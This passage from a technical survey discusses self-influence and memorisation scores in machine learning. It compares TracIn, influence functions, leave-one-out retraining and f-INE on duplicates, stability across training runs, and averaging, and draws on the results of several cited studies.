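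A follow-up test changes how we should read this result. The MNIST images with the lowest and highest self-influence were both stamped, the model was retrained, and the scores were computed again. The lowest score rose from 10⁻¹³ to 75,000, and the highest from 66,000 to 75,000. The low scores in the main experiment were therefore those of the images before stamping. The follow-up shows that an unusual detail can be memorised even on an easy image, and that an audit done before the detail was added would miss it.

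The two stamped images ended with the same score, which suggests that the stamp, not the digit, determined the score. But the test covered only two images and used TracIn, which can give a high score to an example that could be left out with little effect. Hartley and Tsaftaris did not retrain without the stamped image, so we don't know whether its leave-one-out score would also have been high.

The stamps had modest effects on predictions. In a test on 100 random MNIST images, the stamp with the most effect raised the network's average probability for the associated digit to 0.50, compared with 0.44 for a random patch, and some stamps lowered that probability. Data augmentation, which shows the network a slightly altered version of each image on every pass, strengthened memorisation, and the average score on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.018 to 0.13. Hartley and Tsaftaris think this is because each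 altered version acts as another copy of the stamped image.

### Support from other examples

Examples can make each other redundant without being copies. K and Søgaard illustrate this with a drawing of a classifier's decision boundary, the line that separates two classes of points. Two triangles of the same class determine part of the boundary. Removing either one hardly moves it, but removing both changes it completely. Leave-one-out retraining would score both triangles near zero, and K and Søgaard argue that calling them uninfluential would be misleading.

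In their other drawing, the loss on a triangle depends more on a nearby "+" than on the triangle itself, because removing the "+" moves the boundary much further. They use this to criticise a common check on influence methods, which uses a training example as a test example and requires it to be its own most influential training example. In the influence matrix, this means the diagonal entry must be the largest in its column. K and Søgaard argue that this is fair only for a model that memorises all its training data.

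The off-diagonal entries are often called cross-influence. Triantafillou and colleagues use a set's self-influence and cross-influence to predict what happens when we remove the set from training. If both are low, the model hardly changes and still predicts the removed examples correctly. If self-influence is high and cross-influence is low, the model fails only on the removed examples. If both are high, its predictions on other examples suffer too. These outcomes concern the set as a whole, so we can't predict them by adding up its members' scores. In the regression, the two copies each score 0.35, but removing both raises the loss by 12.3.

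*Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (2023) extends Feldman's memorisation score to a set of examples by comparing models trained on all the data with models trained without that set. This catches the copies if we know which examples belong together. 10,000 photographs form about 50 million pairs alone, so in practice we have to choose the groups by similarity, source or cross-influence.

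Differential privacy also gives a weaker guarantee for groups of records than for single records. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the standard bound for *k* records uses *k* times the privacy parameter. With the parameter set to 1, training can multiply a probability by at most about 2.7 for one record, but by up to about 148 for five copies of it. That limit would allow the five copies to raise a model's chance of giving a label from 0.5% to 74%. The model could therefore memorise what the copies share even if each copy had a low score.

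In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained 200,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measured how easily an attacker could tell whether each photograph was in a model's training data. The attack compares the model's confidence on a photograph with that of models trained with and without it, so it depends on much the same difference as self-influence. They then deleted the 5,000 photographs that were easiest to identify as training data, retrained, and ran the attack again.

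With its threshold set to wrongly flag 0.01% of photographs outside the training data, the attack identified 1.5% of those inside it. Among the 45,000 photographs that remained after the deletion, it had originally identified 0.1%. After retraining, it identified 0.6% of them, so deleting the more unusual photographs exposed some that had looked safe.

Carlini and colleagues ruled out several explanations for why removing the most exposed examples exposes others. The scores from two separate sets of 100,000 models had a correlation of 0.9998, so noise was not the cause. The smaller dataset was not the cause either, because deleting 5,000 random photographs, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack about as effective as before. The effect also persisted after they removed 5,275 duplicated images. Their experiments suggest that ordinary examples become outliers when the more extreme ones are removed.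 An example's low score can therefore change even when the example and any copies of it are left alone. If the people whose records are most exposed have them deleted, other people's records may become exposed.

We can also measure how much support an example gets from its neighbours. Ki and Chung (2026) did this in *INFCLIP* for models that learn to match images with captions. They picked 1,000 random image-caption pairs from a collection of about three million and used a pretrained model to estimate which other pairs influenced each one most. Then they trained one model without the 1,000 pairs and another without their most influential neighbours. The 1,000 images matched their captions much less well in the model trained without the neighbours, even though it had trained on the pairs themselves.

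With ten neighbours for each pair, this could remove up to 10,000 pairs instead of 1,000, so the comparison is not quite even. But 10,000 pairs are only about 0.3% of the collection, and removing that many at random would probably have had little effect.

Ki and Chung also gave each pair a support score, the sum of its estimated influences on its ten most strongly linked neighbours. The support score had a rank correlation of −0.60 with a memorisation score estimated from ten models, each trained without a different group of pairs. Well-supported pairs tended to have low memorisation scores, as we would expect if neighbours can replace them. The support score needs no retraining, but it doesn't show whether the support comes from a general pattern or from near-copies.

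### Does TracIn handle copies better?

Garima and colleagues prefer TracIn to leave-one-out removal when the training data contains copies of the same example, because TracIn credits each copy for the training steps that used it.

Suppose the mislabelled point in the regression is corrected, so that all five examples lie on the line *y* = *x*, and the model is trained from θ = 0 in very small steps that use every example equally often. The loss at *x* = 4 falls from 8 to 0. TracIn credits 6.4 of this drop to the example at *x* = 4 and 0.4 to each of the other four. With two copies of the example at *x* = 4, each copy gets 3.6, and with twenty, each gets 0.4. The copies together always get most of the credit, but each copy's score shrinks as their number grows. A reviewer who ranks single examples by TracIn will therefore also find heavily duplicated text low on the list.

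Leave-one-out removal gives every example in this dataset a score of zero, whether or not it has copies, because any single example is enough to determine the line. These scores are correct if we want to know what deleting one example would change.

K and Søgaard point out another complication with the exact version of TracIn, which follows every training step. If two nearly identical examples come one after the other, the earlier one may lower the loss more and get a higher score. The checkpoint version gives them similar scores because it computes their gradients on the same saved models. Garima and colleagues consider this an improvement, since the order of the data would differ in another run.

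Usynin and colleagues report Zhang and colleagues' argument that leave-one-out scores are suitable for measuring the memorisation of rare data because they are insensitive to copies. Researchers who study data valuation have criticised the scores for giving copies no value, and many prefer the Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution over all possible subsets of the data and so splits the credit equally between two copies. Leave-one-out scores also support a causal claim about one example. If a phone number appears on a thousand web pages, deleting any one of them would make almost no difference to whether the model memorises the number, so each page's score should be close to zero. To find out whether the model has memorised the number, we have to remove all thousand pages or prompt the model for it.

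## Stability across training runs and models

Training the same classifier twice on the same photographs gives two different sets of self-influence scores. Whether the difference matters depends on what the scores are for. A company that has to remove a customer's photograph from a classifier already in use needs to know how much that classifier depended on the photograph. Someone cleaning a dataset will train a new model afterwards, so they need to know how much models trained this way depend on each example on average.

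### One model or the average

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* compares training on an example to giving a patient a drug. The drug's effect is the difference between the patient's health with it and without it, but nobody can observe both. Likewise, we can measure how well a finished classifier does on the sphynx photograph after training on it, but not how well the same classifier would have done without it. Feldman's approach avoids this problem by averaging over many runs with and without the photograph. The paper calls the result "architectural" memorisation because it describes a kind of model and a way of training it, not any particular model.

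From a single run, we can therefore learn about only one model, and even then we have to estimate what would have happened without the photograph or train again without it. We also can't see how much the answer would vary between runs. In the earlier retraining example, 95% of the classifiers trained on the sphynx called it a cat, as did 30% of those trained without it, which gave a memorisation score of 0.65. If we had independently trained only one classifier of each kind, the difference between them would be 1 in 66.5% of such pairs, 0 in 32% and −1 in 1.5%. About a third of the time, we would conclude that the classifier hadn't memorised the sphynx at all.

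Training runs also differ in the order of their data. The same paper tracked the Pythia language models through their first pass over the data and found that texts from the end of the pass had the strongest effect on the final model. The effect of many earlier texts had become too weak to detect. How well a model retains a text therefore depends partly on when the text appeared in training, and averaging over random orders hides this.

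Fixing the random start and the order of the data doesn't make the effect of one example easy to predict. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, studied what happens when we change the training loss slightly, for instance by giving one example less weight. Every later training step then starts from slightly different parameters, and the two runs can drift apart. They prove an upper limit on the gap that contains the factor

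exp(2*A* × sum of the learning rates),

where *A* measures how quickly the loss and its gradient can change as the parameters move. Training for twice as long at the same learning rate squares this factor. In experiments with BERT, a language model, and ResNet image classifiers, influence estimates predicted the changes in the parameters only for a limited number of steps.

TracIn has a related weakness because it adds up the effects of individual training steps as if removing one left the others unchanged. Removing a photograph from a run also changes the later steps, so the effect of removing it combines what the photograph taught the classifier with amplified chance differences that would vary with another random start.

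### Influence between different examples

K and Søgaard measured how well influence scores agree between runs, using the influence of training examples on other examples rather than on themselves. They trained small image classifiers on 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, and on about 800 handwritten letters A and B. For each of 200 test images, they ranked the training images by their influence on it, then compared the rankings from two models that differed in one respect. The table gives the average rank correlation, with digits first and letters second.

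| What changed between the two models | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence function | TracIn with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting parameters | 0.04, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.00 | 0.83, 0.94 |
| Order of the training data | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.07, 0.01 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Batch size | 0.12, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.94, 0.94 |

Influence functions and leave-one-out retraining each produced almost unrelated rankings from one model to the next. K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out retraining can't be the standard for judging other methods, because its own rankings are so inconsistent.

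But their task was very easy. The classifiers got between 95% and 100% of the images right, and removing one zero out of 500 can hardly change a classifier's prediction for another zero. If nearly all the true effects are tiny, random variation determines their order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy" because removing one example from a large dataset shifts the typical result so slightly that it takes many runs to see the shift.

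Suppose a photograph's loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. To detect a change of 0.01 in its average loss at two standard errors, we need about 32 runs with the example in the training data and 32 with it removed. Detecting a change of 0.001 takes about 3,200 of each.

The strongest influences were somewhat more repeatable than the whole ranking. For two models trained on the digits from different starting parameters, the top tenths of the influence-function rankings had 26% of their images in common, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

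Much of the agreement behind TracIn's high correlations could come from the classes alone. Half of the 1,000 digits were zeros and half were ones, and training on a zero tends to help the model on other zeros and hurt it on ones. If a method always ranked images of the test image's class above the rest, but ordered the images within each class at random, two of its rankings would still have a rank correlation of about 0.75.

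A method can be stable without being useful. Of the methods K and Søgaard tested, representer points and two simple comparisons of gradients were the least sensitive, but they were also the worst at finding examples that an attacker had planted in the training data.

### The diagonal

Bejan and colleagues tested the stability of self-influence rankings on LongT5, fine-tuned to answer questions, and on a translation model trained from scratch. They trained each model twice, changing the batch size, data order and random seed for the starting parameters all at once, and compared the two rankings of the training set. They also compared the rankings from the question-answering model with those from a larger version (770 million parameters instead of 220 million) and from a version with a different type of attention. The table gives the rank correlations by the layers used to compute the scores.

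| Models compared | Method | First layers | Last layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs, question answering | Arnoldi | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Two runs, question answering | TracIn | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Two runs, translation | Arnoldi | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Two runs, translation | TracIn | 0.87 | 0.90 | – |
| Smaller and larger model | Arnoldi | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Two types of attention | Arnoldi | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

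Rankings agree fairly well between two runs of the same model, but much less between different models. For question answering, scores from the last layers were the most stable across runs but the least stable across models. The last layers alone are therefore probably a poor choice for scoring examples with a small model before training a large one.

Even when two rankings have a correlation of 0.95, a typical example moves by about 5% of the list between them if the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution. In the question-answering data, that is nearly 14,000 places. Reviewers care about the top of the list. For question answering with the last layers, the top tenths of the two Arnoldi rankings shared 88% of their examples. For translation they shared 51%, so about half of the sentence pairs flagged in one run would not have been flagged in the other. Bejan and colleagues think this overlap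 means less for the translation data, because so much of that data is noise.

The paper links the drop in stability across models to churn, the share of test examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Churn was 8.6% between the two runs of the question-answering model, 12.8% between the smaller and larger models, and 13.5% between the two types of attention. Self-influence became less stable as churn rose, but three comparisons are too few to establish a trend.

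Zheng and Jiang also found that models trained with different random seeds ranked their text examples similarly, so they computed their scores from a single model. However, they had frozen the word embeddings and the first four of the model's six layers, so most of the parameters were identical in every run. This must have made the rankings more similar. LongT5 also started from pretrained parameters, which may be why its rankings agreed better than the translation model's.

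Bejan and colleagues' correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 for self-influence and K and Søgaard's 0.01 for influence between different examples don't establish that self-influence is more stable, because the studies also differed in other ways. K and Søgaard used small image classifiers and about a thousand examples, while Bejan and colleagues used language models and hundreds of thousands of examples or more. K and Søgaard inverted the whole Hessian (with damping), while Bejan and colleagues kept only 30 directions of strong curvature and dropped the nearly flat ones, which do most to make the scores unstable. For TracIn, the correlations were nearly the same, at 0.83 to 0.95 for influence between different examples and 0.87 to 0.95 for self-influence.

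### Why the diagonal might be steadier

There are still good reasons to expect self-influence scores to be steadier than scores between different examples. TracIn estimates the influence of one photograph on another by adding up products of two gradients, some positive and some negative. If these come to +5.0 and −4.9 in one run, the total is 0.1. If they come to +4.9 and −5.0 in another run, the total is −0.1, and a photograph that appeared helpful now appears harmful. When TracIn scores a photograph against itself, each product is a square, so nothing cancels. The same small changes would turn 5.0 + 4.9 into 4.9 + 5.0, and the total would stay at 9.9.

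This always holds for TracIn, but Arnoldi iteration may keep directions in which the loss curves downwards, and these subtract from the influence function's score. In one ResNet, Schioppa and colleagues found a curvature of about −5, which was far too negative for the penalty on large weights to offset.

The influence of one photograph on another depends on whether their labels agree and on how similar their representations are in the network, and that similarity can change between training runs. In self-influence, the labels always agree and the representations are always identical, so only the sizes of the photograph's error and gradient can change.

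The diagonal entries also tend to be larger than the rest, as they were in Meeus and colleagues' matrix for question-and-answer records, so random variation of a given size disturbs their order less. The correlation between two runs will be 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 if the true scores have four times the variance of the noise, but about 0.01 if the noise has a hundred times the variance of the true scores.

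A direct test would compute both the diagonal and the rest of the matrix from the same saved models with the same estimator, removing the differences in models, data and method. The rankings would need to leave out the effect of class, which raises agreement only off the diagonal.

### Is it only difficulty?

Self-influence may be stable only because some examples are hard for every model. An example with an unusual input or a wrong label will tend to have a large error in any run, and self-influence depends on the square of that error. In that case, the average loss would give a similar ranking with less computation.

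Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, compared scores that rank training examples by difficulty. They trained the same small ResNet 40 times on CIFAR-10 and computed each score in each run. The scores included the average loss, the area under the margin, the number of times the network forgot an example, and the length of the gradient after 20 passes through the data. The last score gives the same ranking as TracIn self-influence with a single checkpoint, so part of the study concerns self-influence directly.

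The scores all agreed fairly well, and a single dimension accounted for most of their variation. The remaining variation was independent across scores, so combining them did not make the rankings more consistent. This fits the idea that the stable part of self-influence mostly reflects how difficult an example is.

The scores also varied a lot between runs, and more for difficult examples than for easy ones. Kwok and colleagues averaged each score over five runs, did the same with five others, and compared the two rankings. Depending on the score, the median example moved 1,500 to 5,000 places among CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs, or 3 to 10% of the dataset. When they used each ranking to split the data into an easier and a harder half, 5 to 20% of the photographs changed halves. They warn that using scores from a few runs to pick out individual examples, such as mislabelled ones, is error-prone.

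Difficulty also depends partly on the model. Kwok and colleagues trained wider and deeper ResNets, and narrower and shallower versions of VGG, another type of image network. Many photographs were reliably harder for one type than for another. The scores of eight photographs could distinguish a VGG from a ResNet, and only a minority of photographs had scores that did not depend on the model. This makes the drop that Bejan and colleagues found between models less surprising.

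One could test whether self-influence measures anything stable beyond difficulty by taking examples with the same average loss and checking whether two training runs still rank them in the same order by self-influence. Bejan and colleagues' curriculum gained more from self-influence than from signs of difficulty such as passage length, but average loss might have worked just as well.

### Agreement between thousands of runs

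Random variation in the scores shrinks when they are computed from enough runs. Feldman and Zhang checked their memorisation scores, which are self-influence measured by accuracy, by computing them twice on CIFAR-100 from separate sets of 2,000 runs. They then compared which photographs scored above various thresholds in each set. Agreement was high except near a threshold of 1, where few photographs remained, although the scores themselves hardly differed.

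The off-diagonal entries were less repeatable than the diagonal. Feldman and Zhang also searched twice for pairs in which a memorised training photograph helps a model classify a test photograph. One set of 2,000 runs gave 1,095 such pairs and the other gave 1,062, and about 82% of the pairs in each set were also in the other. Some of the disagreement came from influences close to the 0.15 cut-off for a pair. This is the fairest comparison of the diagonal with the rest of the matrix, because the same models and the same kind of estimate were used for both. Even for the off-diagonal entries, 82% is far better than anything K and Søgaard found for retraining.

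Feldman and Zhang repeated the estimates with three other networks (ResNet18, Inception and DenseNet100). The sets of memorised photographs were again very similar, and the differences between them corresponded to differences in the networks' accuracy. This is expected because a more accurate network that fits all its training data has lower scores on average, so fewer photographs pass a fixed threshold.

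Agreement is much higher here than between the language models, where the correlations were 0.43 and 0.29. Feldman and Zhang averaged over 2,000 runs, which removes the differences between runs and leaves only those between networks, while Bejan and colleagues compared single runs. The four image classifiers were also all built from the same kind of layer, so they may have had more in common than two types of attention do. The high agreement is consistent with Kwok and colleagues' results, because networks can agree on most of the ranking while many photographs shift by a small but reliable amount.

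Language models of different sizes also show similar patterns of memorisation. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* found that the pattern across training in a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters could be predicted from the pattern in a model with 410 million, but less well from the patterns in the two smallest models. These patterns describe groups of texts, so they don't show whether the models memorise the same individual texts.

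### Averaging over runs

The simplest remedy is to train several models with different random seeds, compute every example's self-influence in each, and average the scores. K and Søgaard recommend this for influence in general. They argue that an example's influence depends on the model's state, so we should estimate the expected influence over the states that training is likely to produce. In their tests, averaged scores were much more stable, and averaged TracIn was best at finding planted examples on both datasets.

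If the differences between runs are independent, we can estimate how much averaging helps. When single runs have a correlation of *r*, averages over *k* runs should have a correlation of about

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

By this formula, averaging over five runs would raise the translation model's correlation from 0.73 to about 0.93, and a correlation of 0.01 would need 99 runs to reach 0.5. The formula may not hold for self-influence, because Kwok and colleagues found that averaging usually improved the agreement between scores but that gradient-based scores were an exception.

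Averaging multiplies the compute needed for training by the number of runs, and averaging the effects of actually removing examples takes far more. *LoRIF* (2026), which develops attribution methods for large datasets, includes a check against real leave-one-out retraining. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers fine-tuned a small version of the language model GPT-2 on 1,024 sequences of text, then fine-tuned it 50 more times, leaving out a different sequence each time. All the runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters, data order and batches to minimise differences other than the missing text. This took 2,550 runs for 50 sequences, and testing all 1,024 would have taken 51,250. The check measured effects on validation text rather than on the removed sequences themselves, but self-influence would need the same number of runs. Training on random subsets avoids the extra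 runs for each example.

Noise in retraining also makes attribution methods look worse than they are. In a standard test, researchers train models on many random halves of the data and check how well a method predicts the differences between the results. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) divides the variance in results when only the random seed changes by the variance between different halves. For a typical test example, this ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for a language model that judges whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.39 for one that predicts text from Wikipedia.

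If λ is this ratio and each half gets *R* training runs, then

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*).

With one run per half, a perfect method would therefore score only 0.48 on CIFAR-10. With five runs it would score 0.77, and 0.98 and 0.96 on the two language tasks. Some of the poor results for attribution methods on image classifiers may come from the test itself.

Vary and colleagues train at least two models on each half, use the differences between them to estimate the variance of the noise, and subtract it. On CIFAR-10, this left much less error than plain averaging over 20 runs per half. To reproduce the result of the usual five runs, they needed 2 to 5 times fewer runs in total.

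They also treated the attribution scores as noisy, because the scores depend on which trained model supplied the gradients. Using as few as two models, they could usually predict how accurate the average over more models would be. These experiments measured effects on test examples, not self-influence. The noise would matter much more when removing a single example, because that changes a model far less than leaving out half of the data.

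### Predicting the whole distribution

Averaging over training runs can hide differences between them. Suppose classifiers trained without a certain photograph give its label a probability of 50% in every run, while classifiers trained without a second photograph give its label 99% in half of the runs and 1% in the other half. Both averages are 50%, but a reviewer might want to know that the second photograph's label can be learned easily from the rest of the data in some runs and hardly at all in others.

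Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose to predict how removing an example changes the distribution of results over training runs:

1. Train several models on all the data, each with a different random seed.
2. For each model, estimate how its parameters would have moved if training had left the example out, and apply that change.
3. Measure the result of interest, such as the loss on a photograph, for the original and the altered models.
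4. Compare the two sets of results by their means, their variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far we would have to shift one distribution to turn it into the other.

The most faithful way to do the second step is unrolled differentiation, which follows the example's effect through every training step. At each step it updates the accumulated effect using the current curvature and, if the example is in the batch, adds the example's gradient. Unlike TracIn, this captures how earlier steps affect later ones. But it requires a separate calculation for each example during training, so it would take a lot of computation for a whole dataset.

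Influence functions take less compute than unrolling. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that if training settles into a local minimum, and some further conditions hold, the unrolled effect approaches the influence function's estimate plus a part that lies along flat directions of the loss. The proof doesn't require a convex loss. In a small regression problem about the strength of concrete, the two estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the part along the flat directions made hardly any difference.

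In another small regression problem, removing the example that most affected the distribution of predictions left their average nearly the same but made them vary much more between runs. A different example had the largest effect on the average. On MNIST, removing certain training digits was predicted to change the variance of a result but barely affect its mean, and retraining confirmed this.

All of this concerns how one example affects another result. The method would apply to self-influence if the third step used the loss on the removed example itself as the result. But Schioppa and colleagues' finding applies here too, because an estimate that starts from a trained model becomes unreliable when retraining would move the parameters far from that model's.

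### Influence as a test

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines influence by how easily someone could tell from a model's results whether it trained on an example. The paper starts from the problem that an average over training runs doesn't show which of two examples matters more. Suppose deleting one harmful example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while deleting another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and does nothing otherwise. The average gain is the same, but someone who will retrain once should probably delete the first, while someone who will retrain many times and keep the best model should delete the second.

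They therefore look at two error rates. One is the chance of deciding that a model did not train on the example when it did, and the other is the chance of deciding that it did when it did not. In general, lowering one raises the other, and the whole trade-off is a curve. Panda and colleagues prove that after many similar training steps, the curve approaches the one for two bell curves of equal width. A single number μ then describes it, the distance between the two centres in standard deviations:

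μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where α and β are the two error rates and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve.

Suppose we guess that a classifier trained on the sphynx photograph if its top answer is "cat", and that it did not otherwise. This rule is wrong for 5% of the classifiers that trained on the photograph and 30% of those that did not, so μ = 1.64 + 0.52 ≈ 2.17 (the terms are rounded). For the ordinary tabby, the error rates are 1% and 98%, so μ is only 0.27.

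Measuring the error rates directly would take hundreds of runs. The f-INE algorithm replaces them with measurements made during training:

1. After each pass through the data, draw a random batch of training examples and add the example being scored. Draw another batch without it.
2. For each batch, compute how closely the gradients of its examples agree, on average, with the gradient of the test example. For self-influence, the test example is the scored example itself.
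3. Subtract the same measurement from a second model trained alongside, which removes the trend that both models share.
4. After training, compare the list of measurements with the example to the list without it. Try many thresholds for telling them apart, and compute μ from the error rates at each.
5. Report the value of μ with the largest magnitude.

Panda and colleagues say this method needs a single training run, but the auxiliary model requires a second. The compute needed grows with the numbers of examples, parameters and passes, as it does for TracIn. The method also uses variation between passes to approximate variation between runs, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of a different random start. With 20 passes, the error rates can only change in steps of 5 percentage points, and choosing the largest value will tend to exaggerate weak influences.

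In their mislabelling experiment, they gave 20% of a set of MNIST digits wrong labels and ranked the digits by self-influence. On average, f-INE found 13.85% more of the wrong labels than TRAK did and 3.83% more than the influence function did, but only 0.05% more than TracIn. The near-tie with TracIn makes sense. Adding an example to a batch makes the batch's gradient agree more with that example's own gradient, and the increase comes mostly from the squared length of the example's gradient, which TracIn also measures.

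The evidence that f-INE is more consistent comes from off-diagonal entries of the influence matrix, which score one example's influence on another. On a subset of MNIST, Panda and colleagues changed the order of the data and measured how much the sets of most influential examples overlapped between runs. The overlap was much higher for f-INE than for TracIn, TRAK or the influence function. With TracIn, one digit's score was high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later.

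They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on a set of instructions that included 50 added slanted ones about each of two political subjects. They scored every instruction by its influence on test questions about the subject, and compared f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models. For one subject, the top 20% of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the slanted instructions, compared with 44% for LESS. f-INE ranked one instruction in the top 10% that LESS missed. Its gradients usually looked ordinary but occasionally agreed strongly with those of the test questions, and averaging hides this occasional agreement.

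Across three training runs, f-INE scores varied 64% less than LESS scores, relative to their average size. This comparison somewhat favours f-INE, because choosing the largest μ pushes scores away from zero, and dividing by a larger average makes the same variation look smaller. Measuring the rank correlation of self-influence between runs, as Bejan and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.
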